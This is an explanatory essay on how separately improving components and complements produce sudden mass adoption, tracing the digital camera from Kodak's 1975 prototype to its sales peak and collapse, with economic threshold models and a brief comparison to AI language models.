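# How separately developed technologies produce sudden mass adoption: the digital camera, other historical cases, and what they say about AI

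## How separately developed parts can produce a sudden change

Kodak built a working digital camera in 1975. Most of the people who came to own one bought it after 2000.

Products have repeatedly existed as prototypes for decades, with hardly any users, before almost everyone adopted them within a few years. One explanation is that different firms improve a product's parts at different speeds, often for other customers, and the product stays close to useless until the slowest part is good enough. Adoption can then be sudden without a late breakthrough or an abrupt improvement in any part. Willy Shih, who joined Kodak in mid-1997 and ran its digital division, describes the camera along these lines in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline*. The electronics came from general semiconductor technology, which manufacturers could scale up in much larger markets such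 as microprocessors and communications chips. Suppliers sold to anyone who would pay, and a good engineer could buy the building blocks and put a camera together.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, applies the same history to artificial intelligence. In *Gradually, then Suddenly* (One Useful Thing, 2024), he argued that digital cameras were a niche product until their resolution roughly matched a Polaroid's, and then took over the market in a couple of years. He expects language models to change one task after another in the same way. How well the comparison supports his prediction depends on which part of the shift to digital cameras was sudden.

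### Three events that people call a tipping point

A *component* is a part that a product needs to work, such as a camera's image sensor. Often, other firms developed it for other markets. A *complement* is something outside the product that makes it useful, as a home computer did for a digital camera. The *threshold* is the level of quality or price at which a given user prefers the new product to the old one. It varies between users, since a person who wants pictures for a website can accept a coarser image than a person who wants a print for the wall. The *binding constraint* is the component or complement furthest from its threshold, and it holds the whole product back. *Convergence* is the state in which every component and complement has passed its threshold.

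Strictly, a tipping point is the time when adoption goes from slow to fast. Writers also use the term for other events, which can happen years before or after that. One is a jump in a measured capability far above its past trend, which forecasters call a discontinuity. Another is a product becoming usable because its last weak part is now good enough, which can happen before many people buy it.

These confusions come from failing to separate capability, which is what a technology can do when tested, from adoption, which is how many people or firms use it, and how much. The supersonic airliner Concorde was capable but never widely adopted. In the 1996 conference paper *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Rosenberg describes it as a spectacular success in flight performance that cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Adoption can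 also change when capability does not. Mollick gives a small example from 2024 in One Useful Thing. The chat model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write and run small interactive programs inside the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4 had offered a fuller version of that function for over a year, but Claude's was faster and easier to use, and for him that was enough, though this is only one user's impression.

### The weakest part sets the date

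In the simplest model, a product is exactly as good as its worst part. Each part's quality is measured as a fraction of the level the user requires. The product becomes usable when the smallest fraction reaches one, which is when the last part reaches its required level.

In a hypothetical example, part A starts at a quarter of the required level and doubles every year, so it needs two doublings and is ready after 2 years. Parts B and C double every two years. B starts at an eighth of the required level, so it needs three doublings and is ready after 6 years. C starts at a thirty-second, so it needs five doublings and is ready after 10 years.

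| Year | Part A (multiple of required level) | Part B | Part C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | not usable |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | not usable |
| 6 | 16 | 1 | 1/4 | not usable |
| 10 | 256 | 4 | 1 | usable |

Nothing in the table improves suddenly. C improves by about 41% every year, yet a customer who tries the product each January returns it every time until year 10. By then A has reached 256 times the required level, and making A improve twice as fast would not have brought the product forward at all. Faster progress on C would bring it forward, up to a point. If C doubled every year, it would catch up with B after four years, when both would be at half the required level. B would then limit the product, which would arrive in year 6, a year after C was ready.

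*The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) gives the example of a good hi-fi amplifier, which brings its owner no benefit when connected to a poor loudspeaker. The paper's historical cases are similar. James Watt had a better steam engine but no way to bore a cylinder accurately enough for the piston to fit. His first engine used a hammered tin cylinder with felt, paper and oiled rags in the gaps. According to Rosenberg, the engine became commercially practical with the use of John Wilkinson's boring mill. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a steel alloy for cutting tools that could take heavy cuts in hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, up from a previous maximum of 18 to 22. Factories could not use the speed because their lathes could not stand the strain.

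Toolmakers then redesigned the lathes. Rosenberg's main point was that firms cannot search in every direction at once, so they work on the most restrictive constraint, which is obvious from the machines they use. Because bottlenecks attract effort, the parts should become ready closer together in time than a table of fixed growth rates implies. But this works badly when the people who have the problem can't work on it themselves, as when the missing part belongs to a different field.

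The laser is the clearest example in Rosenberg's later paper. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, at first refused to apply for a patent on it because light had never been important to communications. The laser alone was indeed no use to a telephone network, which also needed optical fibre, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre cable, in 1988, carried 40,000, and those of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million. These figures leave out any cables in between, so they don't show how abrupt the change was. Rosenberg adds that an invention also raises demand for whatever would complete it, which prompts people to look for it.

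Before the product that a part will complete exists, the customers of some other industry very often pay for the part. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, called the underlying process "technological convergence", meaning that industries with unrelated products come to depend on the same techniques. This differs from the sense defined above, but the two are related because shared techniques are a reason why a part can mature before its eventual product exists. Rosenberg cites the earliest bicycles, which were made in sewing-machine plants in both England and the United States. Albert Pope made his first "Columbia" in 1878 in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's works at Hartford, and when demand for bicycles fell, many bicycle makers switched to making cars. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies the same analysis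 to computing and communications. Shih's account of the camera fits it too, since Kodak's rivals could use the semiconductor industry without having to finance it.

The economist Arthur (2009), in *The Nature of Technology*, turned this into a general theory. He argues that people build every new technology from existing ones, and that each can then become a component of later ones. *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, a magazine essay he published the same year, lists the components of the Global Positioning System as satellites, computing chips, radio receivers, transmitters and atomic clocks. Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak also tested the idea on a computer. Their program started with one primitive logic circuit, wired copies together at random, and kept any combination that performed a function on a list of desired ones, so that later combinations could use it. After about a quarter of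 a million steps, the program had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits never appeared.

The experimenters wrote the wish-list themselves, so this is an illustration and hardly evidence about economic history. It does show that the weakest-part model assumes each part improves at its own steady rate, whether or not anyone has a use for it. A part with no paying use along the way may stop improving before it is good enough, and then the product never arrives.

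The rule that only the worst part counts is also too strict for most products, because one part can make up for another. Software can clean up the output of a poor sensor, and a bigger battery can power an inefficient chip. The opposite extreme is to multiply the three fractions together, so that a surplus in one part offsets a proportional shortfall in another. With the same invented parts, the result reaches one in year 5, when A is at 8 times its required level, B at 0.71 times and C at 0.18 times. An intermediate rule, the harmonic mean, averages the parts but gives the weak ones extra weight, which puts the date at about year 7.5. Substitution makes the date earlier and less sharply defined, because engineers can trade one part against another and ship something tolerable early.

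Improvements in the old product delay the switch to the new one. Makers of wooden sailing ships introduced some of their greatest improvements between 1850 and 1880, just after the iron steamship arrived, and new labour-saving machinery allowed crews to be cut by two-thirds. Rosenberg cites improvements in gas lamps after the electric bulb as a parallel, but allows that the timing may have been coincidence. In the worked example, if improvements in the old product raised the required level of C by 10% a year, C would take nearly 14 years to reach it instead of 10.

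### How a steady fall in price becomes a rush of buyers

A usable product may still cost too much. Suppose the most that each possible buyer would pay varies, with a median of $300. These limits follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithm of price) with a spread of 0.5, so about two-thirds of them lie between roughly $180 and $495. The price starts at $1,000 and falls by 30% a year.

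| Years after launch | Price | Share of buyers whose limit is at least the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 | $700 | 4.5% |
| 2 | $490 | 16% |
| 3 | $343 | 39% |
| 4 | $240 | 67% |
| 5 | $168 | 88% |

The price falls by the same proportion each year, so each drop is smaller in dollars than the last. Yet half the market starts buying between the second year and the fourth, because many buyers' price limits are close to $300. If the limits had a spread of 1.0, about 11% would buy at the start, 31% after two years and 59% after four, a gradual rise with no clear take-off. With a spread of 0.25, the share would rise from 2.5% after two years to 81% after four.

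Paul David, another economic historian, built a model of this type in 1966 to explain why farmers in the American Midwest were slow to buy the mechanical reaper. He restates it in David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. A reaper saved harvest labour but was a large fixed cost, so it paid only on farms with more than a certain acreage of grain. The biggest farms bought first. Smaller ones followed as the machine became cheaper relative to wages, and after Cyrus McCormick had improved the design of 1834. Write z* for the break-even acreage and F(z*) for the share of farms below it; adoption is then

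D = 1 − F(z*),

and it can rise only if z* falls. If farm sizes follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) with shape parameter γ, where a higher γ means more tightly clustered sizes, and if z* shrinks at a constant rate λ, then adoption traces the familiar S-shaped logistic curve with slope γλ. Clustering and speed multiply. A market whose buyers are twice as alike takes off as steeply as one in which the threshold falls twice as fast. David calls the path a "moving equilibrium", because at every moment each farmer is making the right decision for his own farm, and nobody is slow or ignorant.

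Earlier economists had explained the same curve by people's lack of information about the innovation. In Edwin Mansfield's 1961 model, news of an innovation spreads from users to non-users through chance contact, like an infection, which also produces a logistic (S-shaped) curve. David concedes that many different models fit such data equally well. An S-curve in sales therefore doesn't prove that thresholds produced it. Testing that explanation requires evidence of who bought first and why.

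That evidence is mixed for the reaper. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, added the actual size distribution of farms to David's model and reproduced the S-shaped adoption path for 1850 to 1870. Better reaper design explained the most of it, followed by larger farm operations, then changes in wages and machine prices. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, examined the records of early purchasers and found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among them. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services let farmers use a machine without enough grain of their own to justify it. Olmstead and Rhode take this as a challenge to the usefulness of the threshold model, though it could also mean only that sharing lowers the threshold. Even so, their finding makes it harder to calculate a take-off date from a table of farm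 sizes or household incomes.

A low price also cannot make up for a missing component. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, a study of the farm tractor, distinguishes the number of users from the number of uses. Tractors spread rapidly in the narrow range of work they first suited, chiefly tillage and the grain harvest, and spread to other work only after manufacturers made them more general. The early models had wheels a fixed distance apart and wrecked any crop planted in rows, so a corn farmer would not have replaced horses with one at any discount. Price becomes relevant to such a buyer only after a redesign, and may then be all that matters.

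### Other buyers, and larger volumes

Two further mechanisms can steepen the curve, and it helps to keep them apart from the clustering of limits.

Some products gain value as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. A telephone, for example, is useless to its only owner. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, analysed choices that depend on how many others have made them. David's thresholds are measured in acres, while Granovetter's are the number or proportion of other people who must act before a person does. His main example is a riot. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot unprompted, one will join if one other person has, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the crowd is almost identical, but only the instigator riots because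 no one else's threshold is met.

In Granovetter's other example, the 100 people have thresholds that follow a normal distribution with an average of 25, and the spread grows while the average stays the same. The final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. The first application he lists is the diffusion of innovations, with the case of women in Korean villages who may wait to use birth control until enough of their neighbours do. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from the average level of interest in a group to its distribution. The distribution also matters in the price example above, but there a small change in the buyers produces a small change in sales. With strong network effects, a small change can make the difference between everyone having a product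 and nobody having it. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* records that Thomas Schelling, who worked on similar models at about the same time, found that one population may have several resting points. A camera takes good pictures even if nobody else owns one, so this mechanism should matter far less for cameras than for telephones.

The other accelerator is production volume. Manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience, so each wave of buyers makes the product cheaper for the next. Suppose costs drop by 20% whenever cumulative output doubles. Going from 1% of the market to 16% takes four doublings, which cut the cost to 41% of its starting level. Component makers who already sell to other industries have done much of this learning before the new product ships. Its price can then start low and fall as production for a far larger market grows.

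Learning also gives people a reason to wait. David describes a model he built with Olsen in which buyers expect prices to fall. They wait until the benefit of owning the machine for the next period covers the interest on its price plus the fall in price over that period. For example, if a $500 camera will be 30% cheaper in a year and interest is 5%, a year's use must be worth $175 to the buyer, which is $25 in interest plus the $150 price drop. If the price were steady, it would need to be worth only $25. Falling prices therefore attract buyers but also delay some of them, so a forecaster who looks only at what people say they would pay will expect those purchases too soon.

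### The arithmetic of joint readiness

Predicting when a product will be possible requires estimating the chance that all its parts will be ready. Suppose three parts each have a 50% chance of being ready by a given year. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they depend on the same underlying progress and tend to succeed or fail together, the chance rises towards a maximum of 50%. It could fall below 12.5% if work on the parts competes for the same engineers and money. Even when each part is very likely to be ready, needing many of them lowers the overall chance. With ten independent parts at 90% each, it is only 35%.

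The same applies to dates. Suppose a product needs three independent parts, each equally likely to be ready at any time in the next twenty years. The median date for each part is year 10, and a specialist in each would correctly say so. But the median date for the product, which needs all three, is nearly year 16. A forecaster who averages the specialists' answers will therefore expect the product too early, and may conclude when it hasn't arrived after ten years that it never will.

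But the odds can then improve quickly. In the independent case, the chance doubles from 12.5% to 25% when one part is ready, and again to 50% when a second is, but customers would notice no difference. Sales figures are therefore a poor guide before convergence. In the ten-year example, nine years of zero sales give no information about the tenth, but anyone who plotted part C against its required level could have predicted the date.

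Doing so in practice takes more knowledge than people usually have. Rosenberg observes that when several things are uncertain and a decision-maker does not know how they are related, there is little reason to think a "rational" decision is possible. In the three-part case, not knowing how the parts are related leaves the forecaster's estimate anywhere between zero (if two of the parts can never both succeed) and 50%, even if everyone agrees on the odds for each part. The list of parts may also be wrong. A forecaster who forgets a necessary component will expect the product too early, and one who has not heard of a possible component will dismiss the product altogether, as Bell's lawyers did. Rosenberg mentions an excellent 1981 book on the telecommunications industry that does not discuss fibre optics, although the first transatlantic fibre cable was installed seven years later.

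## The digital camera, 1969 to 1996: invention without a market

The chip that made a filmless camera possible came out of research on computer memory. In 1969 Willard Boyle and George Smith of Bell Labs sketched the charge-coupled device, or CCD, a chip that would hold small packets of electric charge and pass them along its surface. The first paper on it, in April 1970, listed imaging among several possible uses, because light knocks electrons loose in silicon, creating charge for the chip to carry.

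### How a CCD turns light into numbers

A CCD image sensor is a grid of tiny capacitors, each of which stores the charge for one pixel. A lens projects the scene onto the grid, and during the exposure each capacitor collects electrons in proportion to the light that reaches it. A control circuit then changes the voltages across the chip to move the packets of charge step by step to the edge, where an amplifier turns each packet into a voltage. The sensor's output is a sequence of these voltages, one for each pixel.

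Those voltages are analogue, meaning they can take any value, and every copy adds a little error. A separate circuit, the analogue-to-digital converter, measures each voltage and replaces it with the nearest of a fixed set of numbers. At 4 bits per pixel there are 16 possible numbers from black to white, so a pixel that received three-fifths of the maximum light becomes a 9 on a scale from 0 to 15. A computer can store the resulting list and copy it without error. The same sensor also works without a converter if the camera records the voltages themselves, as video cameras of the time and some of the best-known early filmless cameras did.

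Bell's researchers had a crude eight-pixel device in 1970. A former Bell researcher led the CCD work at Fairchild Semiconductor, the first company to sell the chips. By 1974, Fairchild had made one with 100 rows of 100 pixels.

### A camera made of other products' parts

Steven Sasson, a young electrical engineer at Kodak in Rochester, New York, was looking for a use for Fairchild's chip. According to the historian Marsh in *How the Digital Camera Transformed Our Concept of History*, Sasson's boss suggested that he try to digitise an image.

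Nearly everything else in the camera came from other products. Sasson took the lens from a bin of used parts on the production line for Kodak's Super 8 home-movie cameras. It could cover the whole sensor because the sensor was smaller than a Super 8 film frame, he explains in PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*. He copied the converter circuit from a digital voltmeter, according to his 2007 blog post, reproduced in PetaPixel's *The World’s First Digital Camera by Kodak and Steve Sasson* (2010). The twelve 4,096-bit memory chips were standard computer parts, and the recorder was a portable cassette machine for logging data from instruments. Sasson's own work was the circuitry that connected these parts, on about half a dozen boards. With its sixteen batteries, the camera weighed 3.6 kilograms.

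The camera took a picture in two stages because the tape was slow. According to Sasson's description on Digitalkameramuseum's *1975 Kodak Prototype*, it read out and digitised the whole grid in a twentieth of a second and stored the numbers in the memory chips. (At 4 bits each, 10,000 pixels need 40,000 bits, and the twelve chips held 49,152.) It then spent about 23 seconds copying them to the cassette, and could not take another picture until it had finished. Viewing the picture required a second machine, which took another 23 seconds to read the tape, according to History of Information's *Stephen Sasson of Eastman Kodak Invents the Digital Camera*. Laughing Squid's *The First Digital Camera (1975)* describes how this machine filled in extra lines to turn the original 100 into 400 and sent the result to an ordinary television.

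On 12 December 1975 a lab technician, Joy Marshall, posed for the first picture. Her hair was visible, but every tone between very dark and very light appeared as static, which obscured her face. "Needs work," she said, and Sasson continued to improve the camera.

Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), a history of Kodak's attempts to find new businesses, gives three reasons: managers doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television, the resolution was low, and the cameras would be expensive. An earlier draft, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2022), adds a fourth reason, the fear of damaging Kodak's very profitable film business.

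The fourth reason made the story famous, but the other three would have been enough. If Fairchild had been able to supply a 2-megapixel sensor in 1975, with 200 times as many pixels as the one it did supply, the same design would have needed nearly 2,000 memory chips instead of twelve to hold each picture. The recorder would have taken about 77 minutes to put the picture on tape, and it would still have been in black and white.

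Kodak kept working on electronic imaging. It had assigned 22 researchers to image sensors in 1972, and they had a working device in 1979. Two years later Kodak put the sensor into the SP-2000, a movie camera that took more than 2,000 images a second. The camera cost $110,000, and Kodak intended it for factories that needed to study fast-moving machinery.

### The parts that were still missing

A digital camera for consumers had to be cheap, but its pictures only had to be modestly good. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that 80% of the film cameras in use in the early 1980s had cost less than $50, and that a digital camera would have needed more than 2 megapixels to match their pictures. Good 35 mm film could record the equivalent of 10 million pixels or more per frame, but most people were not getting that much detail from their cameras.

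**Sensor resolution.** Engineers came close to 2 megapixels as early as 1986, when Kodak built a sensor with 1.4 million pixels, 140 times as many as Fairchild's chip. The industrial camera that used it was black and white, had a 15-pound power supply and cost between $11,500 and $18,000. The sensors that manufacturers made in large numbers went into video cameras, which didn't need more detail than a television could show. The electronic still cameras that Canon and Sony sold in 1986 and 1987 both had 380,000 pixels. Vinokurova and Kapoor point out that the Japanese manufacturers approached electronic photography as an extension of their video business. So another industry paid to develop the camera's main component, as in Rosenberg's cases, but probably only up to the resolution it needed for its own products.

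**Colour.** A CCD measures how many electrons light releases, but not the colour of that light. To record colour, engineers lay a mosaic of tiny filters over the chip so that each pixel measures only red, green or blue, then calculate the two missing colours at each point from neighbouring pixels. Peter Dillon at Kodak began doing this in 1974 with the same Fairchild sensor that Sasson used, and he and his colleagues published the method in 1976. The filter was ready about twenty years before a mass market could use it. It also increased the demands on the other components, because the missing colours had to be calculated for every pixel.

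**Compression.** An uncompressed colour picture of 2 megapixels takes about 6 million bytes, which would fill more than four of the floppy disks that home computers used in the early 1990s. Compression makes the file several times smaller by discarding fine variations that the eye hardly notices. In 1987 Kodak had a machine for sending pictures over telephone lines that used a method similar to the one an international committee later standardised as JPEG. Better software could make up for limited memory. In 1995 Apple replaced its first digital camera with a model that had the same one megabyte of memory but, with better compression, could hold 16 best-quality pictures instead of 8.

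**Memory.** Sony's 1981 camera stored 50 pictures on a two-inch floppy disk, but they were analogue and no sharper than a television picture. Kodak's professional camera of 1991 stored its pictures on a separate hard drive, attached by a cable. By 1994 a consumer camera could use flash memory, which has no moving parts and keeps its contents without power, but Apple's $749 camera included only one megabyte.

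**Batteries.** A digital camera's sensor, processor, memory and flash all draw current. Vinokurova and Kapoor write in the draft that the cameras of 1991 used batteries that weighed a pound, and that later versions needed ten AA batteries to take 70 pictures. Nickel-hydride rechargeable batteries could take 300 pictures on one charge. Phones and portable computers also needed better batteries, so camera makers did not have to develop them alone.

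**Display.** For more than a decade the industry expected people to view their pictures on a television, through a special player. Kodak's players cost $1,900 to $3,900 in the late 1980s. Buyers of Apple's 1994 camera could not see a picture until it was on a computer, and they could not delete individual pictures, only everything in the memory. According to Marsh, Casio's 1995 QV-10 was the first digital camera with a built-in LCD screen.

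As more people bought personal computers, manufacturers came to regard the computer as the place to view and keep pictures. But high-resolution files needed more memory and faster processors than most home machines had. Connecting a camera was also awkward. Apple's camera transferred pictures over a serial cable, and Apple sold separate versions for Macintosh and Windows with different cables and software.

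**Printers.** Most people wanted prints. To produce something like a photograph, a colour inkjet printer needed better inks and print heads that placed the drops more accurately. Vinokurova and Kapoor cite a 1996 Canon inkjet that could take ten minutes to print one 8-by-11-inch colour photograph. At that speed, printing the equivalent of a 24-exposure film would have taken four hours, and the owner also had to buy the ink.

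In the worked example with three parts, one slow part was enough to hold the product back. The digital camera of the mid-1990s had several weak parts, each weak in a different way. High resolution was available only at a professional's price, and printing was affordable but slow. Buyers who only wanted pictures for a computer screen could ignore the printer and accept a coarse sensor, and they were among the first to find a digital camera worth having.

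### Products that came too early

Sony showed the Mavica, short for "magnetic video camera", in Tokyo on 24 August 1981. It was analogue and was not on sale in 1981, although people often call it the first digital camera on the market. The prototype had 279,300 pixels, which made its pictures slightly worse than a television's. Sony estimated a price of about $660, plus $220 for the viewer.

Sony's Mavica camera came out six years late. Vinokurova and Kapoor attribute the delay to poor image quality, the high price and the effort to establish the floppy disk as an industry standard. When Sony launched the camera in the United States in 1987, it cost $4,000, six times the estimated price.

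Canon had reached the shops first, in July 1986, with the RC701 at $2,595. A viewer cost another $2,695, a colour printer $6,500 and a machine for sending pictures by telephone $19,900, which brought the full set to $31,690. An amateur with a $50 film camera could get prints made at the photo counter of any drugstore.

Electronic cameras were ready for news organisations about a decade before they were ready for families, because news organisations needed pictures very quickly and could accept low resolution. A photographer at a distant event could send a picture down a telephone line straight away, without developing and delivering film. The low quality hardly mattered in a newspaper, because newsprint is coarse too. *Popular Photography* compared the output of Canon's printer to photographs on low-quality newsprint, and newspaper photography was one of the uses Canon intended. Sony had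 designed the Mavica for consumers, but its target market shifted to the press during the six-year delay. In 1989 CBS News in New York received pictures from Tiananmen Square through Kodak's equipment for sending images by telephone, after the Chinese government had blocked satellite video.

Kodak targeted professional photographers who cared about resolution. Its DCS of 1991 combined the body of a Nikon F3 film camera with the first colour sensor of more than a megapixel, so owners could keep the lenses they had. The six models cost between $20,000 and $25,000, and Kodak had sold 974 by 1994, for total revenue of at most about $24 million. In 1992 a securities analyst, Ty Govatos, estimated Kodak's operating losses on electronic photography at $200 million to $400 million a year.

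For consumers, Kodak tried to avoid the weak sensor. Its Photo CD, announced in 1990 and introduced in 1992, let customers keep using their film cameras. The photo shop scanned the developed film and returned a disc with up to 100 pictures at about 18 megapixels each, a far higher resolution than any digital camera offered. Kodak hoped that people who had seen these pictures would find the ones from its rivals' electronic cameras unacceptable.

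A disc cost $20 and the player, made by Philips, $350 to $500. This was less than the $900 that a Mavica cost by then, but few consumers bought the system. Part of the reason, Vinokurova and Kapoor argue in the draft, was that Kodak had designed the Photo CD for businesses with many images, such as estate agents, and then sold it to families because its consumer division was the largest. Under the weakest-part model, another possible reason is that resolution was no longer the constraint. The pictures on the disc had 16 times the resolution of the television on which most buyers would see them. Customers also still had to buy film, wait for the shop and pay for developing. The hybrid kept film's advantages over the digital camera but had few of the advantages for which people later gave up film.

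Apple's QuickTake 100 came closest to a consumer product. Kodak designed it, with a sensor based on the one in its second professional camera, and Apple sold it from 1994 for $749. Its maximum resolution was 640 by 480 pixels, or 0.3 megapixels, as Marsh reports. The draft by Vinokurova and Kapoor incorrectly gives 0.1 megapixels, which may come from the camera's coarser setting of 320 by 240 pixels, or 0.08 megapixels.

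The sales figures conflict too. The draft gives sales of 40,000 cameras and describes Apple as disappointed. The published history gives 80,000 in the first year, eight times the number of digital cameras sold until then. The second figure is better to use because it comes from the later, peer-reviewed version and is sourced to a 1997 interview with Don Strickland, a former Kodak manager, though it is still one man's recollection. If it is correct, only about 10,000 digital cameras had been sold before 1994, nineteen years after Sasson's first picture.

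Neither figure amounts to mass adoption. Worldwide sales did not reach a million a year until 1999. Apple discontinued its digital cameras in 1997, by which time several companies known for photography were selling their own.

### How good were the forecasts?

Several people at Kodak tried to predict when digital cameras would replace film. Their attempts are a test of whether someone who follows the progress of a product's components can predict when the product will be widely adopted.

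Sasson made his estimate while presenting the prototype to managers. He used Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. By his account in PetaPixel, he set 2 million pixels as the target and estimated that reaching it would take 15 to 20 years. Marsh gives the same estimate as 1990 to 1995 and adds that it was enough for Kodak to shelve the project.

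Going from 10,000 pixels to 2 million is a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, that takes just over 15 years, from December 1975 to early 1991. But the answer depends on how many pixels count as equal to film, and people at Kodak used other figures. Walter Fallon, the chief executive, said in 1982 that a 35 mm frame of the company's new colour film was equivalent to about 18.5 million pixels.

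| Pixels needed to match film | Basis | Doublings from 10,000 | Date at two years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Pictures from cheap film cameras | 7.6 | 1991 |
| 10 million | A 35 mm frame, according to Vinokurova and Kapoor | 10.0 | 1995 |
| 18.5 million | A 35 mm frame, according to Fallon | 10.9 | 1997 |

Because the component improves exponentially, a ninefold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only six years, which is a strength of the method. The assumed doubling time matters more. If it had been three years instead of two, the 2-megapixel camera would have come in late 1998.

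The actual rate depended on which sensors were counted. The best in Kodak's laboratories went from 10,000 pixels to 1.4 million by 1986, doubling every year and a half. At that rate, they would have reached 2 megapixels in 1987. The best sensor in a camera for under $1,000 was the QuickTake's in 1994, at 0.3 megapixels. That is 4.9 doublings in about eighteen and a half years, or one every 3.7 years. Moore's law describes what chipmakers can put on a chip at a reasonable cost, so the slower series is the relevant one for a consumer product, and it was well behind the prediction. A likely reason is that pixels don't benefit from shrinking as transistors do, since a pixel half as wide collects a quarter of the light.

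The accuracy of Sasson's estimate therefore depends on how strictly one reads it. Kodak's first consumer camera appeared 18 years after the prototype, within his range, and he has taken some satisfaction in that while saying he was right for the wrong reasons. But he was estimating when digital pictures would compete with film. In 1994 the camera that consumers could afford had less than a sixth of the 2 megapixels in his estimate, and the one that came close cost at least $20,000.

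His calculation also covered only the sensor. It left out price, batteries, memory, compression, screens and printers, several of which were still inadequate in 1995. A careful forecaster in 1975 could not have listed everything the digital camera would need, and would have wrongly included the television. The prototype displayed its pictures on a television, so it was natural to assume that customers would use one too. The home computer, which later replaced the television as the place to look at pictures, was then a kit for hobbyists.

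The most successful forecast is also the least documented. According to the draft by Vinokurova and Kapoor, Kodak forecasts anticipated as early as 1978 that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002, so the forecasters had the right decade more than twenty years in advance. The draft mentions these forecasts in one sentence, without figures, and the published history does not repeat the claim. Former employees gave Vinokurova and Kapoor some of Kodak's forecasting models, but neither version presents them. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the forecasters had considered batteries and printers, or had extrapolated a single trend and been lucky.

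Business writers often mention another forecast, a 1981 study by Vincent Barabba, then Kodak's head of market intelligence, which supposedly gave the company about ten years to prepare. Vinokurova and Kapoor interviewed 27 of Kodak's decision-makers and worked through its archives, but they don't mention the study in either of their accounts. If Barabba did predict ten years, that meant 1991, when a digital camera cost as much as a car. This would have been a fair forecast of when the technology would begin to compete, but about a decade too early for the loss of the mass market.

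George Fisher, who left Motorola in 1993 to run Kodak, had far better information than anyone had in the 1970s. Working digital cameras existed, some of the best were Kodak's own, and he could see what each part cost. "We thought that digital would come fast," he said later, but it did not. He expected Kodak's digital business to break even in 1997, but it lost $440 million that year.

In 1978 Kodak's planners were right to within a decade about an event more than twenty years away, while Fisher was later wrong about the next four years. This comparison does not support the hope that forecasts improve as the event comes closer. But Fisher's task required more precision, because an error of five years was enough to ruin a business plan but would not have spoiled a forecast for "the 2000s". Two forecasts are also too few to show that distant dates are easier to predict, and people may remember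 the early one because it turned out well.

Fisher responded with what he called an interim strategy, which meant more hybrids. One was the Advanced Photo System, a smaller film format with some digital features that Kodak and four Japanese companies launched in April 1996. They had started work on it in 1991, intending it for the years before digital cameras became competitive. They did have those years, but the smaller film gave a less sharp picture than ordinary 35 mm, and in 1997 the companies sold fewer than half of the eight million cameras they had expected to.

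## The digital camera after 1996: mass sales and the collapse of film

While Kodak and its partners were introducing a smaller film, Casio was cutting the price of digital cameras. Its QV-10 cost 65,000 yen in 1995, and its 1996 successor, the QV-10A, cost 49,800 yen. *Systematic Survey on Digital Still Cameras*, Ohkawa's 2008 history for Japan's National Museum of Nature and Science, credits these two models with starting the growth of the consumer market. Digital cameras outsold film cameras in 2002, and Kodak went bankrupt in 2012.

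### Sales from 2000 to 2025

The Camera & Imaging Products Association (CIPA), the Japanese camera industry's trade association, has counted its members' worldwide shipments of digital cameras, excluding camera phones, since 1999. Annual shipments first reached 100 million in 2007 and peaked at 121.5 million in 2010, according to the CIPA press release in Imaging Resource's *2010 global digicam sales set new record*. They then fell almost as fast as they had risen. CIPA's *2021 Outlook on the Shipment by Product-Type Concerning Cameras and Related Goods* (2021) reports 8.9 million for 2020, 58.4% of the 2019 total. PetaPixel's *Camera Shipments Increased for Consecutive Years for the First Time* (2026) reports a low of 7.87 million in 2023 and a small recovery to 9.44 million in 2025.

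In 2001 Japan shipped 14.75 million digital cameras, 42.7% more than in 2000, and 27.6 million film cameras, 13% fewer. These figures are from the Japan Camera Industry Association, reported by Tsai and Sauve in *Japan*, a DIGITIMES news item. Digital camera shipments in 2004 were 59.77 million, according to CIPA figures reported by CDRinfo.

| Year | Digital cameras shipped (millions) | Source |
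|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10.3 (from the growth rate) | Tsai and Sauve |
| 2001 | 14.8 | Tsai and Sauve |
| 2003 | 43.4 (from the growth rate) | CDRinfo |
| 2004 | 59.8 | CDRinfo |
| 2007 | 100 | Imaging Resource |
| 2010 | 121.5 | Imaging Resource |
| 2017 | 25.0 | PetaPixel |
| 2019 | 15.2 (from the growth rate) | CIPA |
| 2020 | 8.9 | CIPA |
| 2023 | 7.9 | PetaPixel |
| 2025 | 9.4 | PetaPixel |

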